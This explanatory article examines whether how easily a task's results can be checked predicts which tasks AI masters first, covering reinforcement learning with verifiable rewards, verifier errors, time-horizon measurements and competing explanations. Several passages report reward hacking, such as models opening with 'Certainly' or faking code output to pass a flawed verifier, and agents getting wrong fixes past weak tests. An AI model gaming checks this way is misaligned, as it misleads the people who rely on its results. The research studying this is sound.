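# Ease of verification as a predictor of which tasks AI masters first

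## Checking, rewards and reinforcement learning

Since 2025 many AI researchers have held that AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. The usual examples are competition mathematics, computer programs that come with tests, and board games. On this view, AI lags at work such as choosing a research direction because nobody has an automatic way to tell a good choice from a bad one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gave the idea its best-known wording in 2025 as verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Other researchers think that different causes better explain the order in which AI masters tasks, or that the gap between easily checked tasks and others will close.

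Here, a task is checkable if an automatic procedure, called a verifier, can tell good results from bad ones cheaply and reliably. The verifier may be an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or the rules of a game. When a task is hard to check, people have to judge the results, which is slow or expensive, and they may disagree. Checking may matter so much because of how companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

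### Imitation and reinforcement

A language model learns in two ways. One is imitation, in which the model takes in a stretch of human-written text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token the human wrote more probable. Developers do this over huge amounts of text, and often again over a smaller set of chosen questions and answers, a stage they call supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has to judge the model's own output, because the human text is the target. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts several training methods into one formula and lists no reward function for supervised fine-tuning.

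Imitation therefore also works on hard-to-check tasks when there are plenty of good human examples. But in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek argued that copying human reasoning limits a model's performance and keeps it from finding better ways to reason that no person would use.

Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is the only information about what a right output looks like, so this kind of training needs a verifier or a substitute for one. For some years the usual substitute was a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI replaced the reward model with a verification function and named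 the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek's training runs show that replacing reward models with rule-based checks allows longer training with less risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. The company avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in this way. Its experimental model R1-Zero trained against rule-based checks for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek did use a reward model to train R1 for general helpfulness, which has no such check, but in the last stage it used that reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

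Most developers train models by imitation first and reinforcement second, the two-stage pipeline that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes. R1-Zero skipped the supervised examples, but it still started from a base model that had learned from text. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

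In RLVR, an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and earn only a single pass or fail at the end, whereas imitated text supplies a target at every token. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) contrasts the "weak but scalable" feedback of RLVR with the richer labels of supervised training, and lists as an open question when pass-or-fail rewards are enough. In practice, developers compensate for the sparse feedback by training on many attempts.

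### One training step

RLVR takes place in an environment, meaning a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and a verifier. Most current systems use a recipe from *DeepSeekMath*, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four operations:

1. The model makes a group of independent attempts at the same task. They differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
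2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how each attempt did relative to the rest of its group.
4. The program shifts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The formula in the third operation is

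advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that the model makes 8 attempts and 2 of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Other results give other values:

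| Attempts that pass, of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, and so, in the other direction, does a rare failure. At the two ends the signal disappears. If all 8 attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the parameters stay where they were. The same happens if all 8 fail. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

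*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that as the model improved, it reached a 100% pass rate on more and more questions, leaving fewer in each batch that it could learn from. The team discarded questions that the model always or never solved and kept sampling until the batch contained only questions it solved some of the time. Added after several other changes, this raised the model's AIME score from 42 to 50. Training therefore requires both a verifier and tasks that the model can solve at least some of the time, which may help explain why AI took years to master some checkable tasks.

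Checks also have to be quick because training involves so many attempts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. A program can compare that many answers with a key, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 440,000 hours, more than 200 working years. Karpathy accordingly says that a task must be resettable, efficient and rewardable for this sort of practice.

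### When the check is wrong

Real verifiers pass some wrong results and fail some right ones. False passes matter most on tasks the model rarely gets right, where even a modest rate of them can mean that most rewards go to wrong answers. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier passes all of those but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the rewards go to right answers. Once the model gets half its attempts right, that share rises to 91% with the same verifier.

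A model can still learn from a reward that is wrong two times in three. Rad and colleagues showed mathematically that, if errors are random, the direction of learning depends only on the pass rate of right attempts minus the pass rate of wrong ones, which in the example is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. When the difference is above zero, wrong answers become rarer as training goes on, and the noise affects only the speed. By their equation, the model in the example would at first learn a little over half as fast as it would with a perfect checker. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

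The assumption that verifier errors are random is the problem, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on attempts at the same question, where independent errors would give zero.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how random and consistent verifier errors affect learning by planting them in a verifier for decimal arithmetic. Random errors, and a consistent refusal to accept one answer format, mostly just delayed learning. Consistent false passes did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled below the level of clean training. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began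 opening with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and again stalled. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed to near zero. The overall error rate at the start did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

Those errors were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied natural ones by training models on the same programming tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or a tougher set of about a hundred. In the main run, close to half of the original tests' false passes were real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of false passes had not grown. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result is reassuring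 about short training of weak models but doesn't show what a stronger model would do with the same gaps over a longer run.

Gaps in tests are common even in programming, the standard example of a checkable task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. When one AI model tried to get wrong fixes past the tests, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference solution; with a stronger model, 57.8% did. Rajan also sampled 873 accepted fixes from the training data of an open coding agent, all of them different from the reference, and model reviewers judged between 6.4% and 10.5% of them wrong. Tests can reject correct solutions too. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark did so.

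### Tasks that carry their own check, and answer keys

Some tasks come with a verifier. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules, and nobody needs to know the outcome beforehand. Similarly, if a programming task comes with tests, one can check a program by running them. By contrast, a competition mathematics problem is checkable only because somebody has already solved it and written down the answer. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that without this "privileged information", checking such an answer becomes almost as hard as finding it.

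The difference matters most for problems no one has solved. When a task has a built-in check, that check can guide a search for new solutions, as in Kim's example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Answer keys exist only for solved problems, so training with them relies on the further assumption that practice on solved problems makes the model better at unsolved ones. Matching an answer key also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics depended only on the final answer, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a correct derivation.

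A major advantage of answer keys is that people can make more of them. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that a simple program could compare the answers without error. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new version was a + b + c, a whole number. This produced about 17,000 problems with integer answers. How easily a task can be checked therefore depends partly on how much work someone has put into making it checkable. Rubrics, which are written lists of marking criteria, extend this approach to tasks with no single right answer. Tests for code also have to be written. Kim notes that a model may have test cases during training, but in use it often has only a description in words and must infer the tests itself.

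### Time horizons and uneven profiles

Judging which tasks AI masters first requires a measure of mastery. The most quoted is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with 50% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals to do each task and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% version. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

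A model's time horizon does not measure how long it can work on its own, and a two-hour horizon does not mean it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

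METR's standard time horizon has a serious limitation as evidence about verification, because it measures progress on checkable tasks. METR chose tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can score. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

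Researchers call this pattern jagged, meaning that a system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But the unevenness does not always match how easy the work is to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own coding agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the figures. The agents managed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers can run, test and time inference code, so something other than the lack of a check must explain that last weakness.

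## The view that ease of checking sets the order

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the 2025 essay that introduced the law, Wei predicted a "jagged edge of intelligence", in which AI would be much smarter at verifiable tasks because they are much easier for it to solve.

The essay starts from the observation that solving a problem and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. A Sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

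In verifier's law, Wei goes beyond the proportionality people usually quote and predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He argues that deep learning has managed to optimize virtually anything people can measure, and that anyone who can verify solutions to a task can build a reinforcement learning environment for it.

### The five conditions

Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

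1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

He cares about these conditions mainly because a neural network learns most when developers can take many gradient steps (the parameter changes that follow each batch of attempts) and each step carries a lot of signal. Speed and scale determine how many steps developers can take, and the other three conditions determine how much the model learns from each.

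The speed of checking matters even to a lab with unlimited checkers, because each training step usually waits for the scores of the current batch. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. If every check took five seconds and all the checks in a step ran at once, the waiting would add up to about 14 hours. If each check took a day, the waiting would add up to 28 years, and if each check were a two-year diet trial, it would add up to more than 20,000 years. Wei thinks this is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

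Graded rewards help where pass-or-fail rewards give no signal, as when every attempt at a programming task fails. If the verifier scores each program by the share of tests it passed, some attempts will usually score higher than others, and the model can learn from the difference. Wei notes that most benchmarks don't give graded rewards but says that one can get a continuous reward by averaging over many examples. Averaging helps in comparing two models, but it doesn't help a model learn from a problem that it always fails.

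Objective truth and low noise are closely connected. If people disagree about which output is right, the reward for the same answer depends on who judges it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed pass-or-fail checker can then be perfectly accurate, under the paper's definition of accuracy.

Wei uses each of the following tasks as an example of easy or difficult checking, but does not score them on his conditions. A plausible scoring would be:

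| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though a lucky guess passes | No |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Yes | Yes, for a computer | Yes | Yes | Possible, by counting correct digits |
| Code with tests | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes, by share of tests passed |
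| Essay, checked for facts | For the facts only | No | Only at high cost | Partly, since accuracy is only one part of quality | Yes, by share of claims that hold up |
| New diet | Mostly, once people agree on an outcome | No | Hardly, since each diet needs its own trial | No, since people vary | Yes, by health measurements |

The first three tasks differ from the last two mainly in speed and scale. A diet trial gives finer scores than an answer key does, so graded reward alone would predict the wrong order. The conditions therefore probably shouldn't count equally, but Wei gives no weights.

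The 900-digit sum has almost no asymmetry, since checking it means redoing the addition, but it does very well on the five conditions because a computer can redo the addition with very little computation. For training, then, the check must take little computation, but it doesn't have to take less than solving the problem. Asymmetry matters more when nobody has the answer yet and no existing program can produce it.

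Code with tests does worst on noise, because passing tests is an imperfect sign of good code. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Tests measure whether a program does certain things, so training a model against them does less to improve it at the rest of a programmer's job.

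Wei's main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size, which Wei thinks meets all five conditions. A program can quickly check that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and rank attempts by the size of the outer one. It can't confirm that no smaller hexagon exists, so in practice success means beating the best known answer. Ordinary machine learning aims for systems that can handle new problems, so a system that did well on only one would have failed. Wei points out that this is no drawback when that one problem is unsolved and valuable.

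AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence for the argument about gradient steps because it improves candidate solutions without changing the parameters of the language models that propose them. It shows how much easy checking can help a search, which is a different benefit from making a model easier to train.

### Where the idea came from

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument long before language models. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposed that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it sound "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". His main example was chess. Early programmers wrote rules about which moves to make in which positions, but as the rules piled up, they interacted in unexpected ways and made the programs brittle. Programs that searched ahead prevailed because they could check for themselves whether a move led to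 a good position. Even Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied on people to tune the formula it used to score positions, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own.

Sutton worried that if people have to find and fix every error, a system can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. His principle is stricter than Wei's law because it requires the system to do its own checking, while an answer key held by the developers is enough for Wei's. Sutton was also less optimistic about how easy checking would be. In a note written the day before, Sutton (2001) gave the example of a book lying on a table. Anyone can state that fact in a few words, but describing even some of the experiences that would confirm it, such as the sight and feel of the book in someone's hands, is very complicated.

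In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) gave eight criteria for tasks suited to machine learning, the third of which was clear feedback with definable goals and metrics. Others included large sets of digital examples, tolerance for error, and no need for long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense. They were writing mostly about supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. One limit they noted is that a system that copies doctors' diagnoses may be no better than the doctors. But if developers train it on the results of later biopsies, it can diagnose skin cancer more accurately than doctors.

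Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criterion that tasks should not require long chains of reasoning has held up poorly, and they had already noticed the kind of exception that would undermine it. Long chains of reasoning help in Go and chess, but a computer can simulate both games quickly and perfectly, and so produce millions of correctly labelled examples. They added that most real-world domains lack such simulations. Answer keys and test suites have since played a similar role in mathematics and programming, which supports the view that ease of checking matters more than the length of the reasoning. They also expected automation to reach creative work such as engineering design wherever a computer could evaluate the solutions.

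In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy turned the idea into a rule for predicting which jobs computers will take over. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor would have been whether someone could specify a task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Programmers then wrote the procedure by hand, which Karpathy calls Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, developers specify an objective and training finds a neural network that meets it. He writes that Software 1.0 "easily automates what you can specify", while Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify.

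Karpathy asks whether an AI can practise the task. He requires an environment to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Efficiency roughly covers Wei's speed and scale, and rewardability covers much of the rest of Wei's criteria. Wei has no equivalent of the resettability requirement, which rules out a good deal of work. For example, a diplomat can't repeat the same negotiation a thousand times with people who forget the previous attempts.

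Karpathy also leaves more room than Wei for progress on tasks that are hard to check. Models may still learn skills they can't practise in this way through imitation, which he considers weaker, or through the "neural net magic of generalization", where training on some tasks happens to improve others. A fast gain on a hard-to-check task would therefore surprise him, but it wouldn't refute his view. By the time of the talk summarized in *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), he had added a second factor, the attention AI labs give a domain.

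Economists apply the same contrast more to the use of AI than to its training. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people can safely automate a task, even if nobody can write down how to do it, when the AI costs less than a worker's wage and the cost of verifying the result stays below a limit. The paper contrasts protein folding and mathematical proofs, where results are easy to check, with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. If this is right, ease of checking would affect which jobs AI takes over, even if it didn't affect what AI can learn, because customers can trust work they can check.

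### Checking during the work itself

Wei and Karpathy both concentrate on training. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that easy checking also helps after training. The company can use an easy check to train the model, and the model can later use it to find and fix its own mistakes while doing a job.

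At run time, an agent writes a set of tests, measures its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats. Greenblatt thinks this works when good tests are fairly easy to write and run, and when the results show what to fix, so that the program can improve bit by bit. Even an agent with poor judgment may then succeed. In his trials on very large software projects, agents often chose the wrong priorities and declared themselves finished too early, but such mistakes weren't catastrophic because the agents could keep iterating.

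Checking matters most on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Without checking, the agent succeeds 13% of the time. If it catches and repairs 95% of its errors, it succeeds 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps, it has practically no chance without checking, but with checking it still succeeds more than a third of the time.

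Greenblatt accordingly ranks tasks in three tiers, from the strongest AI performance to the weakest:

1. Software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, including for the agent while it works.
2. Tasks that the developer can readily check for training or evaluation but that the agent can't easily check itself.
3. Tasks that are harder to check.

He thinks the gap between the first and second tiers is much larger than the gap between the second and third. This is his impression rather than a measurement of the tiers, but he does estimate far longer time horizons on first-tier tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. If he is right, much of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from what agents do at run time, and a verifier that exists only in training helps less than Wei's argument implies.

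Competition mathematics doesn't fit the ranking very well. Only the developer has the answer key, which would seem to put the subject in the second tier, yet it is one of the areas where AI has improved most. This may be partly because models can often check an answer by substituting it back or solving the problem another way. The problems are also short compared with a software project that would take people years, so there is less to gain from repeated repairs.

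Other research supports the idea that the benefit of checking at run time depends on the task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the calls models made to tools, such as search engines, to find an answer and to verify one. Verifying took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the difference grew as tasks got harder. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studied models that judge proposed solutions. Relative to how well they solved each task, models were best at checking Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. Checking also improved results more on these tasks than on the others.

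Greenblatt treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension. Some software, such as programs that run across many machines, is hard to build in small steps even when it is easy to test. He also finds that AI has bad "taste", his word for making sensible calls in cases that aren't straightforward, and that its taste is improving more slowly than its general agentic skill.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested a different explanation for the same successes. When the job is to rebuild an existing program, someone who knows little about the project can pick one failing test, look up what the original does, and fix that one thing. A huge team of such people could finish the project. On this reading, agents do well largely because the work splits into small pieces, and the really long tasks may effectively be only days long. Greenblatt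 broadly agreed. The tests help make the work easy to divide, so it is difficult to tell how much of the agents' success is due to easy checking.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who cite verifier's law may mean any of three things. The weakest is that AI tends to do better on tasks that are easier to check. This is a correlation, so it allows for exceptions and other causes.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for the correlation within METR's tasks and found almost no sign of it. The researcher had an AI model score each task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could easily check its own score and a version of Greenblatt's category. The researcher then compared these scores with how much better or worse four recent models did on each task than their time horizons predicted. The three properties picked in advance as most promising had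 small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, only whether known approaches were enough to solve the task had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against the correlation because the uncertainty was large and a program could already score every task in the set. The study could therefore compare only different degrees of checkability, which is like looking for the effect of height on basketball skill among professional players. The result does suggest that the law is a poor guide to finer differences between software tasks. The study's author still believes that AI's abilities are uneven, but concluded that simple, measurable properties don't easily describe the pattern.

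The second claim is Wei's proportionality. Read literally, it needs a scale for verifiability and another for ease of training, and nobody has supplied either. Even the effect of noise alone isn't proportional. In the earlier example based on Rad and colleagues' equation, a verifier that passed 10% of wrong answers made early learning more than 40% slower. Combining all the conditions into one number would be harder still. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the split between easy and hard verification to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a reader commenting on it predicts that AI will automate tasks that are just expensive to check much sooner than the other hard ones. It seems fairer to treat the law as a rough ranking.

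The strongest claim is that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. Wei needs the second condition because, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* points out, a task can be fully verifiable and still computationally intractable, meaning that solving it would take an impractical amount of computation. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is a likely example. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying, but no publicly known method finds the factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A wrong guess also gives a learner very little information about how to make a better one.

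But the condition that a task be possible to solve also protects the claim from counterexamples. If AI fails at a checkable task, a defender can say that the task wasn't possible, or that AI will solve it later. If "possible" means solvable with unlimited time, factoring large numbers counts, and the claim that AI will master it is probably false for any useful deadline. If "possible" means solvable by the methods AI uses, the claim is nearly circular, because AI can already be expected to solve the tasks its methods can solve.

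The meaning of "easy to verify" is also flexible. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests, so a defender of this view could classify a task as checkable only after AI has mastered it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* illustrates a related problem. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an AI safety experiment and scored the results against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have found little difference between them, and the author thinks the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023, although the same 14 requirements later separated good attempts from bad ones.

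The claim becomes testable if "possible" means that people or existing programs already do the task at a reasonable cost, and if someone scores the task's checkability before seeing how AI performs. It also needs a deadline. Wei gives a loose one, predicting that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. This version excludes many of the discoveries that make AlphaEvolve exciting, because nobody knew beforehand whether a better answer existed. It includes ordinary, testable work such as the inference software that OpenAI's agents struggled with. If agents still fail at such work several years from now, the strong claim will be wrong.

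## The view that other causes set the order

Wei himself thinks other factors matter besides ease of checking. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of a talk he gave at Stanford, lists three more rules for guessing where AI will improve fastest. He expects digital tasks to come before physical ones, tasks that people find easy before those they find hard, and tasks with plenty of data before those with little. If human data matters most, a good test suite won't help much with a task that nobody has written about, and AI may learn a well-documented task early even if nobody can easily check the results.

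### Plentiful human data

A model that learns by imitation should do best where it has seen many similar examples. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) shows how this alone could make a system's abilities uneven. He represents the truth in some domain as a random, jagged line, like a chart of share prices. The AI is given only scattered points on the line and makes the best possible estimate between them. Midway between two known points, the expected squared error is proportional to the width of the gap, so halving the gap halves it. Such an AI can be right about one question and badly wrong about a similar one for reasons unrelated to how easily the answers can be checked.

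Translation fits this explanation well. According to the summary of Wei's talk, AI is already strong at translating between languages with a lot of data and is improving more slowly on the rest. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* defines low-resource languages as those with too little computer-readable data, which can include languages with many speakers. A bilingual judge can check a translation about as quickly in one language as in another, so ease of checking doesn't explain the difference.

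Programming allows a sharper comparison, because the tests can stay the same while the amount of human-written code changes. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems with six tests each and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best score in any esoteric language was 11.2% (9 of 80). Python has about 685,000 public repositories on GitHub, while Brainfuck, the most common of the five esoteric languages, has about 2,000.

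The models had the language's documentation. The 11.2% score came from a version of the test that also let them run their programs, read the errors and try again, up to five times. Being able to check its work easily as it goes therefore isn't enough for a model that barely knows the language.

But scarce data can't fully explain the results either. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Some of these languages are harder to write, and most human programmers would struggle with them too. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

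Wei allows one exception to his rule about data. If a task has a single clear measure of success, a system can generate its own data by practising, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. This can fail, as it did in Universe, an early OpenAI project. Khire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* describes how the project's agents saw only the pixels of a screen, clicked and typed, and earned rewards for results such as booking a flight. The task was digital and checkable, and a leading lab was working on it, but the agents didn't know what a button was, and random clicking rarely earned a reward. Karpathy, who worked on agents of this kind, now thinks the attempt came too early, because the agents needed the knowledge of the world that models get from human text and images.

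This is the same problem as when all eight attempts in a group fail. Human data can raise the pass rate above zero, and reinforcement learning can then raise it further, so the two explanations are partly complementary. They conflict over tasks that either are easy to check or have many good examples, but not both. If data matters more, AI should learn hard-to-check tasks with many good examples before easy-to-check tasks with very few.

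### Lab attention and commercial value

Karpathy refined his view in 2026, saying that skill depends on a task being verifiable "plus 'labs care'". His example was the large improvement in chess play between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes it to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the training text, rather than to general progress, as some people had thought. Chess moves were just as easy to check before that decision. On his account, the model also improved by imitating the added data, so the example is stronger evidence for the influence of data and labs' attention than for verifier's law.

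Karpathy uses the same idea to explain odd failures. He says a leading model could rework 100,000 lines of code and still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there. He also complains that models write bloated code and can't simplify it, probably because their training includes no good reward for elegance. He sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks the labs haven't done it yet.

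Karpathy also posted an AI-written summary of the talk, which gives a rough formula for his remarks in which a spike in ability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. He didn't give this formula in the talk, and it fits his own example of chess badly. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a task with almost no economic value should show almost no spike, but AI improved at chess even though chess has little economic value. Economic value probably matters mainly because it attracts training attention, in which case the formula counts it twice.

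Training AI on a task is expensive, so labs have to choose which tasks to work on. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments. They report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A basic copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs about $300,000. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even that is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

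Mathematics and programming came first in this market. By the time of the interviews, office work was growing fastest, including tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Some interviewees thought demand for mathematics was shrinking. One founder said labs concentrate on what is valuable and what is quantifiable.

Labs can also give attention to skills that have no verifier. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers may find or generate large amounts of text about a niche of healthcare or finance, then clean up that text, to make a model do well in the niche. If attention is the main cause, AI should improve first at the more valuable of two equally checkable tasks, and a determined lab should be able to make fast progress on a task that is hard to check.

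### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and he thought it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

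*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that the human genome is too small for evolution to have written skills directly into the brain. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, but recording the strength of every connection in the brain would take around 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Evolution could therefore only improve the brain's design and its way of learning. Erdil expects these improvements to be greatest for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving.

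Erdil also suggests recognizing such skills by the gap between the best people and the typical person. If evolution has refined a skill for a long time, nearly everyone should be good at it, so the gap should be small. A wide gap, as in mathematical research, suggests that evolution has done little to refine the skill and that AI may catch up soon. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate software, the abstract parts of research, novels, music, and parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Ease of verification also predicts early automation for software, but late automation for novels and management.

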